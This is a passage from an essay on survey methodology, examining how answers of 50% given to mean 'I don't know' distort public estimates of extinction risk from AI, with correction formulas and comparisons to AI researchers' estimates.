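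A much larger survey of the US public used similar ranges and also had an "I don't know" option. GovAI, a research organization that studies how to govern AI, ran the survey before ChatGPT was released, and its *Appendix B* lists the questions and results. GovAI asked 573 people how likely AI was to cause widespread harm within the next 10 years, an outcome much less severe than extinction. The most common answer, chosen by 19%, was "equally likely as unlikely", the label for 40–60%. Another 9% said they didn't know.

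The equally wide ranges on either side, 20–40% and 60–80%, got 16% and 12% of answers, so the middle is about 5 or 6 percentage points above their average. Some of that excess may come from people who had no idea but didn't want to say so. But many people may simply have thought the chance was about even, since widespread harm is much less extreme than extinction. AI didn't stand out among the 15 global risks in the survey, and a larger share of people chose the middle for ten of the others. For synthetic biology, 23% did, about 10 points above the average of the neighbouring ranges.

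A better clue comes from questions that GovAI asked all 2,000 respondents. Respondents estimated the chance that, within 10, 20 and 50 years, machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human.

| Answer | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely as unlikely (40–60%) | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| Very likely (more than 95%) | 7% | 18% | 41% |
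| I don't know | 13% | 14% | 16% |

The share of people who chose the middle halved between the 10-year question and the 50-year question, while the share who said "I don't know" rose slightly. At least half of those who chose the middle for 10 years must therefore have chosen another answer for 50 years. They seem to have had some view about the subject, since their answers changed with the time frame in the way one would expect. If most of the people in the middle had chosen it out of ignorance, they should have stayed there, because people generally know less about the next 50 years than about the next 10.

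This is mildly reassuring about middle answers in surveys that offer "I don't know", but less so in surveys that don't. Without that option, the 13% to 16% who chose it would have had to give a number, and some of them might well have given 50.

The same respondents were also asked what the long-run effect of such machines on humanity would be, with answers in words rather than numbers. About 12% chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and 18% said they didn't know. If a similar share of the public has no idea how likely extinction from AI is, a survey that requires a number will get quite a few answers from people who have no idea. We don't know where on the scale those answers fall.

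### Extinction from any cause

*Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, the survey in which people typed their answers into a sentence, asked about human extinction in general. An intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, ran it in July 2018 with 395 US workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Half of them read that humans might "go extinct" and the rest read "be wiped out", but the wording made no significant difference.

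The table combines the published results with a ceiling on the share of exact 50s, which the survey didn't report.

| | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Share answering at least 50% | 6% | 13% | 30% |
| Most that can have answered exactly 50% | 6% | 13% | 12% |
| Median confidence (0 to 100) | 80 | 65 | 57 |

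For 50 and 100 years, the upper limit on the share of people who answered exactly 50% is just the share who answered 50% or more. For 500 years, the most common answer was 10%, given by 48 people (12% of the sample), so no more than 48 can have answered 50%. About 118 people (30%) answered 50% or more, so at least 70 or so of them must have answered above 50%. Even if every answer of 50% meant "I don't know", well over half of that 30% would remain.

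The ceilings for the shorter periods are less informative. Anywhere from none to all of the people who gave extinction within 100 years a probability of at least 50% could have answered exactly 50%.

After each answer, people rated their confidence on a slider that ran from "I have no idea" to "I am totally sure". Colin could have said he didn't know by leaving the slider at the bottom. The median rating was above 50 for all three periods, and the most common rating was 100. The intern had expected low ratings, because people in a few earlier interviews about extinction had sounded very unsure.

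*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* treats this as some evidence that people weren't picking numbers arbitrarily. But it also notes that 49 people wrote in the comments, without being asked, that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. Some of them may have been quite confident about numbers they had just come up with.

A reader of the study offered a good explanation for the high confidence ratings. Suppose experts think the chance of some event is one in a million, and a respondent agrees with them but doesn't remember the number. She types 1% because that feels like the bottom of the scale. Asked how confident she is, she says "very" because she is sure the event is very unlikely, even though 1% is 10,000 times the estimate she agrees with.

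The reader's explanation fits the results well. Respondents were most confident about the next 50 years, for which the median estimate was 1% and a third of them answered 0. Their confidence fell as the estimates rose. But people may also find the distant future harder to predict, so this pattern doesn't prove the explanation.

We can learn very little about the answers of 50 from the confidence ratings. For extinction within 100 years, 87% of respondents gave an answer below 50, so the median confidence of 65 mostly reflects their ratings. Everyone who answered 50 could have set the slider to "I have no idea" and the overall median could still have been 65. An analyst with the raw data could look at the ratings of the people who answered 50, but shouldn't compare them with the ratings of people who answered 1. People who answer 1 may look confident only because they are sure the event is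 unlikely, so the 50s would look like guesses in comparison even if they all came from people like Ruth.

Earlier surveys about extinction gave quite different results, and their formats don't suggest that answers of 50% were the main reason. In 2017, Spencer Greenberg asked people on Mechanical Turk about extinction within 50 years and gave them eighteen options, six of them below 1%. According to the summary in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, 11% to 18% of people in his studies chose 50% or more, compared with 6% in the 2018 survey, where people typed a number.

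Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin found that showing people the answer options removed the bump at 50 for other risks, which would suggest the opposite result here. The extinction surveys had different samples and were a year apart, so comparing them isn't a proper test of the format. Greenberg's list may also have drawn people towards options well above 50. Still, showing people a list of numbers evidently doesn't guarantee fewer high answers about extinction.

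Greenberg's medians were even less stable. He asked two samples of more than 200 people each the same question, with the same wording, and their medians were 1% and 0.00001%. A few people answering 50% to mean "don't know" couldn't cause a difference that large. The difference suggests that many people had only "very unlikely" in mind and chose more or less arbitrarily among the small numbers.

### From 2% to one in 30 million

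The clearest evidence that people choose small numbers loosely comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022, the institute held a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated risks to humanity, and it asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions. When the graduates answered in percent, their median estimates were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause.

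In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". It also showed them ten example probabilities, including those of a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the median was 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

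An estimate of 2% is 1 in 50, so the median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. Don't-know 50s can't explain this. Suppose that 182 of the 912 graduates, or about a fifth, had answered 50% to the question about AI without meaning it. Removing them all would leave 730 answers, and the median would lie between the 365th and 366th lowest instead of between the 456th and 457th. It might fall from 2% to 1%, or to some smaller number that a few people had typed. It would fall to 1 in 30 million only if about half of the remaining people had typed something like 0.000003% or less.

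The people who answered 50% can't have caused the gap by answering differently in the new format either. Even if the same 182 people had all answered "1 in a billion" in the follow-up survey, they would have made up only a fifth of the sample, and a median of 1 in 30 million requires half the sample to answer that low or lower. Unless a large share of the graduates had answered 0% the first time, many people who had given small percentages must have given far smaller odds in the follow-up. The new format also still allowed fifty-fifty answers. Colin could have entered 2, and he could have seen what that meant from the coin in the list of examples.

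The more likely explanation is that many graduates thought extinction from AI was very unlikely but had no particular number in mind. People who think this way tend to write 1 or 2 when asked for a percentage, since few people type decimals, but they can write a million as easily as a hundred when asked to fill in "1 in X". Reading the examples about lightning and future presidents may also have made them feel that "very unlikely" calls for an X in the millions.

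The follow-up survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it's hard to say how much each change mattered. To find out, researchers could show another group the same examples as percentages, such as 50% for the coin and 0.0003% for lightning. They could also ask for "1 in X" answers with much more ordinary examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

Neither median is obviously the better measure of what the graduates believed. An answer of 2% may be too high for people who meant "almost impossible". But an answer of 1 in 30 million implies that extinction from AI by 2100 is a third as likely as a random newborn becoming US president, and many people who gave such answers had probably not made that comparison.

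Fifty-fifty answers would still strongly affect the mean. If 999 people answered "1 in 30 million" and one answered "1 in 2", the mean would be about 1 in 2,000. That is 15,000 times the median, and almost all of it would come from the one answer of "1 in 2". When people answer in percentages, the small answers are much larger, so a single 50% makes less of a difference. A "1 in X" question may get more careful answers from people who think extinction is very unlikely, but the mean would be almost useless unless the analyst knew what each person who answered "1 in 2" meant.

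The graduates were also careless with numbers that weren't probabilities. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the survey with the institute, reports that their median estimates were 2500 for the year of human extinction and 9 billion for the number of people still to be born. About 130 million people are born each year. At that rate, 9 billion more people would be born by the early 2090s, about 400 years before the predicted extinction. Even if birth rates fell sharply, the two estimates would be hard to reconcile.

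Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, since the person with the middle answer to one may not have the middle answer to the other. But some graduates may have given the world's future population, for which 9 billion is plausible, instead of the number of births. The institute didn't ask people to explain their estimates, so it can't tell who misread the question, who guessed and who worked out an answer.

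## How much do the estimates change when these answers are reclassified?

If nobody has measured what share of the 50s in a survey about extinction from AI mean "don't know", an analyst who wants to correct for them has to try out different shares. The analyst also has to make an assumption about whether people like Colin would have given low numbers, high numbers or much the same numbers as everybody else if they had thought the question through.

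One formula covers both unknowns. Let *M* be the published mean, *q* the share of all respondents who gave a don't-know 50, and *m* the average answer that these people would have given if they had worked out a probability. Then:

corrected mean = *M* − *q* × (50 − *m*)

The formula replaces the 50s with *m*. Rethink Priorities estimated a mean of 26% for extinction from AI by 2100. If 10% of the answers were 50s that meant "don't know", and those people would otherwise have averaged 20%, the corrected mean is 26 − 0.1 × (50 − 20) = 23%.

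The methods for dealing with don't-know 50s differ mainly in what they assume about *m*. Even leaving the answers alone assumes that *m* is 50.

### Dropping the answers

The simplest correction is to treat the don't-know 50s as missing and average the rest:

mean after dropping = (*M* − 50*q*) / (1 − *q*)

The numerator subtracts what the 50% answers contributed to the mean, and the denominator adjusts for the smaller number of respondents. The table applies this formula to the 26% figure from Rethink Priorities, using three hypothetical values of *q*.

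| Assumed share of don't-know 50s (*q*) | Mean after dropping them | Lowest and highest possible mean | Position of the new median among the original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.7% | 23.5% to 28.5% | 47.5th percentile |
| 10% | 23.3% | 21% to 31% | 45th percentile |
| 20% | 20.0% | 16% to 36% | 40th percentile |

Even a share of 20% would lower the mean by only six points. A survey on another subject found a similar share. According to Gouret, 12,628 people gave a number when the 2008 Health and Retirement Study asked about the stock market, and 2,124 of them (17%) answered 50 and then said they were unsure about the chances. But a 50% chance that stocks will rise is a much more natural answer than a 50% chance of human extinction, so this figure may well be too high for a survey about AI.

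Suppose 1,000 answers are listed from lowest to highest, with a median below 50. Dropping 100 don't-know 50s removes answers only from the upper half, so the median of the remaining 900 is at about the 450th answer in the original list, or the 45th percentile. In general, dropping a share *q* of all answers in this way moves the median to the old percentile 50 × (1 − *q*). For the Rethink Priorities survey, the new median would be 15% or lower, depending on how close together the answers just below the old median were.

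Dropping people avoids making up answers for them, but the new mean describes the whole public only if the dropped people would have averaged the same as everyone else. At a *q* of 10%, this means assuming that Colin and people like him would have averaged 23.3%. The new mean is also too low if some of the dropped answers came from people like Ruth.

### Letting the missing answers be anything

An analyst who doesn't want to guess what Colin would have said can calculate the mean twice, once with every don't-know 50 replaced by 0 (*m* = 0 in the formula) and once with every one replaced by 100 (*m* = 100). The mean must lie between the two results, *M* − 50*q* and *M* + 50*q*. When *q* is 10%, these bounds are 21% and 31%.

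Gouret uses bounds of this kind in his test for empty answers. Following the economist Charles Manski, he describes them as a region of agreement among researchers, since everyone who accepts the basic assumptions has to accept the bounds too. But they can be very wide. *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions* describes Manski and Molinari's attempt to bound older Americans' average chances of survival while assuming very little about how people round. The bounds were too wide to be of much use.

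For a *q* of 10%, the bounds on the mean are ten points apart, which is much more than the usual margin of error in a survey of over 2,000 people. The published mean is always midway between the bounds because 50 is halfway between 0 and 100, but that doesn't make it the best estimate. The upper bound would require everybody with no idea about extinction from AI to be certain, on reflection, that it will happen.

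A milder assumption narrows the range a lot. If people with no idea would have averaged no more than 50%, the mean lies between 21% and 26%. The published figure is then an upper limit, because the don't-know 50s either raised the mean or left it unchanged.

As long as the median is below 50, replacing a 50 with a higher number doesn't change it, because the answer stays in the upper half. Replacing 50s with zeros lowers it. If *q* is 10%, the new median must therefore lie between the old 40th and 50th percentiles, so Rethink Priorities' median of 15% could fall but not rise.

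For the share answering at least 50%, the upper bound is also the published figure. The lower bound is *q* points below it.

### Borrowing answers from similar people

An analyst can instead fill in the missing answers of people who have no idea, using the answers of similar people. Statisticians call this *imputation*. If Colin is 45, left school at 18 and worries a little about AI, the analyst might give him the average answer of other people who match him on all three, or copy the answer of one of them at random.

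Suppose that 10 out of 100 people give don't-know 50s. Of the other 90, 40 are very worried about AI and give an average answer of 40%, while 50 aren't worried and give an average of 10%. The published mean for all 100 is 26%, and dropping the ten people would lower it to 23.3%. If all ten are unworried, the analyst replaces each 50 with a 10 and gets a mean of 22%. If all ten are very worried, each 50 becomes a 40 and the mean is 25%. (These numbers are invented.)

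If worry predicts what people with no idea would have said, this correction is better than dropping them. It still assumes that an unworried person with no idea would have answered like an unworried person who had an estimate. That assumption could be wrong, because two people can have the same age, degree and level of worry even if one has read several books about AI and the other has never thought about extinction.

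Pollsters do something similar to imputation when they adjust their results to match the population, as Rethink Priorities did. If an analyst dropped the don't-know 50s from the raw answers and then adjusted the rest in the same way, the remaining people with little education would count for more, in effect answering for those with the same level of education whom the analyst had dropped.

People who give don't-know 50s seem to differ from other respondents. Kleinjans and van Soest found that college graduates were 8 or 9 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar people with only a high-school education to give a don't-know 50 when asked whether their health would limit their work. Older people were more likely to give one. For the other three questions they examined, they estimated that there were too few don't-know 50s to say reliably who gave them.

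They also found that people who tended to answer 50 when they meant "don't know" were more likely to refuse questions or say "don't know" outright. The correlation between the two tendencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.97, depending on the question. An analyst who drops these 50s therefore removes more of the kind of people the survey had already lost to nonresponse.

But an analyst has to be careful with evidence of a difference, because the method of calculation can create one. Gouret calculated the return that each person in his survey expected from the stock market. Most people with uninformative answers appeared to expect a loss, and most with informative answers a gain. Gouret attributes this pattern mainly to the way the calculation turns percentages into expected returns, rather than to pessimism among uninformed people. Colin's 50 makes him look like a pessimist about AI in much the same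 way. To find out whether he is one, an analyst needs other information, such as how much he worries about AI.

### Redistributing the excess

In 2002, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues proposed a correction for surveys that had already used an empty box, where it was too late to ask anyone what they meant. They presented two procedures, each with the same two steps:

1. Infer how many people would have answered 50 if the survey had shown them a numeric scale from 0% to 100%.
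2. Take the 50s in excess of that number and redistribute them over other answers.

They tested both procedures on some of their earlier data. Then they applied them to the judgements of experts on groundwater pollution and on bioremediation, the use of living organisms such as bacteria to clean up pollution. They included experts because specialists may also give too many 50s.

Neither step requires the analyst to know which people had no idea. To illustrate both steps with invented numbers, suppose that 150 out of 1,000 people type 50 for the chance of extinction from AI, and the mean answer is 26%. In the Dutch survey by Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 13% of answers were 50 when people filled in an empty box and 9% when they used a linear scale, after rounding. If the scale had the same proportional effect here, about 104 of the 150 people would still answer 50, and the excess would be about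 46.

If the analyst spreads the 46 answers in the same pattern as the other 954, the overall mean falls to 24.8%, the same as if she dropped them. If she spreads them evenly from 0 to 100%, their average is still 50%, so the overall mean stays at 26%, but the share answering at least 50% falls by about 2.3 percentage points.

Spreading these answers evenly fits the suggestion from the 2002 research that people who type 50 to mean "I don't know" would probably choose any number on a linear scale. If that is right, the redistribution that best reproduces what a scale would have shown leaves the mean unchanged.

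The first step also requires data from outside the survey, such as an experiment that compared answer formats. The ratio of 9 to 13 comes from questions about health, death and the weather. To get a ratio for questions about AI, an analyst would need to give one random group an empty box and another a scale. An analyst who is collecting new answers anyway could just as easily ask people what they meant.

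### Rounding, empty 50s and refusals in one model

All the methods so far take *q* as given or estimate it from another survey. Kleinjans and van Soest instead estimated how many 50s were empty from the pattern of answers. They used the responses of 14,584 people aged 50 or over to the Health and Retirement Study between 1994 and 2006. Their model describes each answer in three steps:

1. The person has a belief between 0% and 100%. It depends on characteristics such as age, education and wealth, and on a personal leaning that stays the same from one interview to the next.
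2. The person gives a number based on that belief, gives no number at all, or says 50 regardless of the belief.
3. A person who gives a number based on the belief rounds it to the nearest 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50.

The last step matters because a coarsely rounded 50 can stand for any belief between 25% and 75%. Gouret (2016) warns in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* against taking answers at face value when people round this coarsely.

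Among people with the same characteristics and leanings, the share who answer 50 is then:

*e* + *a* × (sum over *r* of *p*ᵣ × *b*ᵣ)

Here *e* is the share of respondents who say 50 regardless of their belief, and *a* is the share who give a number based on their belief. For each rounding unit *r* (1, 5, 10, 25 or 50), *p*ᵣ is the proportion of the second group who round to the nearest *r*, and *b*ᵣ is the chance that a belief lies within *r*/2 points of 50.

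The model separates the two parts using the other answers. Somebody who rounds to the nearest 50 will say 0 when they believe 10%, and 100 when they believe 90%, so if coarse rounding explains a large spike at 50, there should also be many 0s and 100s. If there are few, rounding can't explain the whole spike, and the model counts the leftover 50s as empty.

| Chance of… | Answered 50 | Estimated empty 50s | Empty share of all 50s |
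|---|---|---|---|
| Health limiting work within 10 years | 31.8% | 22.1% | 70% |
| Working full-time past 62 | 14.7% | 4.5% | 31% |
| Receiving an inheritance within 10 years | 3.9% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Leaving at least $10,000 to heirs | 6.7% | 0.05% | 1% |

The first two columns of figures are shares of everyone asked in the latest round that included the question. The last column comes from dividing one by the other. Kleinjans and van Soest conclude that rounding explains almost all the 50s outside the health question, but this overstates its role for working past 62, where nearly a third of the 50s remain unexplained.

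These results are hard to apply to AI because they vary so much between questions. If don't-know 50s were as common in Rethink Priorities' survey as the model estimates for the health question, dropping them would lower the mean from 26% to about 19%. If they were as rare as for the question about leaving money to heirs, the mean would still be 26%.

*Rounding, Focal Point Answers and Nonresponse to Subjective Probability Questions*, a later version of the study, added questions about the stock market and living to 75. Kleinjans and van Soest again found that empty 50s mattered for only some questions. Once they allowed for rounding, empty 50s and refusals didn't have a large effect on the estimated distribution of people's beliefs. This is moderately reassuring, although none of the six questions was about a remote disaster.

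Unlike dropping people who gave an empty 50, the model can estimate their beliefs from their answers in other years. The Health and Retirement Study interviewed the same people every two years, so someone who gave an empty 50 in 1998 might have given a considered 20 in 2002. The model also allows for the possibility that people who tend to give empty 50s have systematically higher or lower beliefs than others. A poll that asks about AI only once doesn't provide a second answer to use in this way.

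Extinction from AI would also test the model's assumption that, among similar people, beliefs follow a bell curve cut off at 0 and 100. The model attributes extra answers at either end to rounding. Rethink Priorities estimated that 13% of the public would answer exactly 0. If many of them sincerely think extinction from AI is impossible, the model could misclassify them as people who round to the nearest 50. It would then attribute many of the 50s to the same rounding and count too few as empty.

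### How far could the figures fall?

The 2018 survey *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* asked about extinction from any cause, but its figures are enough to calculate a limiting case. Suppose every answer of 50 or more about the next 100 years was a don't-know 50. Then *q* is 13%, and the mean falls from 16% to (16 − 6.5)/0.87, or about 10.9%. The share answering at least 50% falls from 13% to zero.

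The table shows the same calculation for all three periods. For 500 years, at most 12% of people answered exactly 50, so *q* cannot exceed 12%.

| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible *q* | 6% | 13% | 12% |
| Mean, before and after | 8%, 5.3% | 16%, 10.9% | 29%, 26% |
| Median, before and after | 1%, 1% | 5%, between 1% and 5% | 20%, at most 20% |
| Share answering at least 50%, before and after | 6%, 0% | 13%, 0% | 30%, 20% |

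The median for 50 years is still 1% after the correction, because about 39% of respondents answered below 1% and another 19% answered exactly 1%. For 100 years, 36% answered 1% or less, which leaves the new median above 1% and no higher than 5%.

The share answering at least 50% is the most sensitive of the three statistics to reclassification. Every 50 that means "don't know" counts fully towards it, so the share can fall to zero while the mean falls by about a third. It changes less when many of the high answers are above 50% rather than exactly 50%. For the 500-year question, about a fifth of the remaining sample is still above 50% after the 50s are removed.

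The limiting case for 100 years is more extreme than the real answers could have been. The survey reports a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the mean, of 23 percentage points. If nobody had answered above 50, the standard deviation could be at most about 22 given the other published figures, and only if roughly another 16% of respondents had all answered just under 50. Some people must therefore have answered above 50, so the true share can't fall to zero.

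Even a smaller correction can change the mean by more than its margin of error, which is about 2.3 points either way with 395 respondents and a standard deviation of 23. If 10% of the answers about the next 100 years were 50s that meant "don't know", dropping them would lower the mean by 3.8 points, to 12.2%. The margin of error doesn't account for this change because it covers only chance differences in who took part in the survey.

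All these corrections adjust only for people who answer 50 because they don't know, which usually lowers the estimate for an unlikely event. Some people may also answer 0 without having any idea. Suppose that half of the 13% who answer 0 in Rethink Priorities' estimate don't know, and that an equal number of people answer 50 for the same reason. Dropping only those 50s lowers the mean from 26% to 24.3%. Dropping both groups leaves it at 26.1%, because their combined average is 25%, close to the average for everyone else.

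Some evidence suggests that answers of 0 and 100 can be unreliable too. *An interpretation of focal point responses as nonadditive beliefs* examined people's estimates of their chances of working full-time past 62. People who gave the same focal answer (a round number that many respondents choose) in every interview were quite accurate. Those who switched to a focal answer only as they approached that age gave probabilities more extreme than their real chances. Correcting the 50s while trusting every 0 will tend to understate how worried the public is.

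### The gap between the public and AI researchers

The public gives higher estimates than people who work on AI, and answers of 50% that mean "don't know" might explain why. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares language models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers who answered a survey question in 2023. The researchers estimated how likely advances in AI were to lead to human extinction or to an equally lasting and serious loss of human power. Their mean estimate was 16.2% and their median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

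The public mean of 26% is 9.8 points higher. Rearranging the formula for dropped answers gives the share of don't-know 50s that would account for a gap between a mean of *M* and a lower target *T*:

*q* = (*M* − *T*) / (50 − *T*)

For a target of 16.2%, this is 9.8/33.8, so about 29% of the public would have to have answered 50 without any idea of the chances. That is more than Kleinjans and van Soest estimated for any of the questions in the table, and more than the 17% for the stock market in 2008. A share that high would be surprising, though the published mean and median don't rule it out.

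Matching the medians could require dropping just as many 50% answers. To lower the public median from 15% to 5%, the analyst would have to drop them until the middle remaining answer was 5%. If 35% of the public had answered 5% or less, for example, *q* would have to be 30%.

The comparison would also be unfair if the analyst corrected only the public's answers. Researchers can say "fifty-fifty" out of ignorance too, and Bruine de Bruin and colleagues thought it worth correcting the judgements of pollution experts. If 10% of each group gave don't-know 50s, the correction lowers the public mean to 23.3% and the researchers' mean to 12.4%, so the gap grows from 9.8 to 10.9 points. Applying the same correction to both groups always widens the gap, because it divides the difference between the two means by 1 − *q*.

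Rethink Priorities asked the public about extinction by 2100, while the researchers' question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. A person with settled views should give a higher number to the researchers' question, since it covers more outcomes and more time. If both groups had answered the same question, the public's estimates might have exceeded the researchers' by even more.

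Similar summary figures also don't mean that two groups thought about extinction in the same way. The researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23 points, so their mean, median and spread almost exactly match those in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* for extinction from any cause within 100 years. But the AI researchers and the Mechanical Turk workers answered different questions, and these figures don't show how many people in either group had no idea.

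### Reporting "no idea" as a result

Instead of replacing or hiding the answers of people with no idea, an analyst who has identified them can report how many there were and then give everyone else's estimates. With a *q* of 10%, a report on Rethink Priorities' question might read: "Ten percent of people had no idea what the chances were. The rest gave an average of 23%." It could add that the average for the whole public would be between 21% and 31%, depending on what the people with no idea might have said.

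A single corrected mean doesn't show how many people were left out of it. In the 2008 Health and Retirement Study, Gouret reports, 2,998 people said they didn't know the chances for the stock market, and another 2,124 answered 50 but then said they were unsure. Together they made up about a third of the 15,727 people interviewed. The remaining answers come only from people who have expectations about the stock market, so it would be misleading to present them as "what Americans expect."

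People who have no idea how likely something is still make decisions related to it. Gouret points out that people who can't give a meaningful probability for the stock market still decide whether to own shares. Colin can vote for or against a candidate who wants to regulate AI without having a probability of extinction in mind. A politician trying to predict how voters will respond to the subject would learn more from knowing that one in ten has no idea than from a change of a fraction of a percentage point in the average estimate.

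Combining the groups can also make trends over time misleading. Suppose that in one year 20% of people have no idea and answer 50%, while the other 80% give an average answer of 20%. The published mean is 26%. A few years later, only 10% have no idea, and the others still average 20%. The mean has fallen to 23% only because fewer people are guessing, but a newspaper might report that the public has become less worried about AI.

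The case for replacing the answers is strongest when someone needs one number for the whole population, for example to compare countries where different shares of people have no idea. Dropping those people would mean comparing only the better-informed part of each country. Imputation could include everyone, as long as the analyst also reports how much of the result depends on imputed answers. The share of people recorded as having "no idea" also depends on how the survey lets them say so.

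Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution of answers, because a mean and a standard deviation are unlikely to describe percentages like these well. This would help a great deal with surveys that never asked people what they meant, because the number of exact 50s sets an upper limit on *q*, even if nobody knows how many of them meant "I don't know". For instance, if 12% of the public had answered exactly 50 to Rethink Priorities' question, the mean would be between 22.7% and 26%, depending on how many of those answers were dropped.
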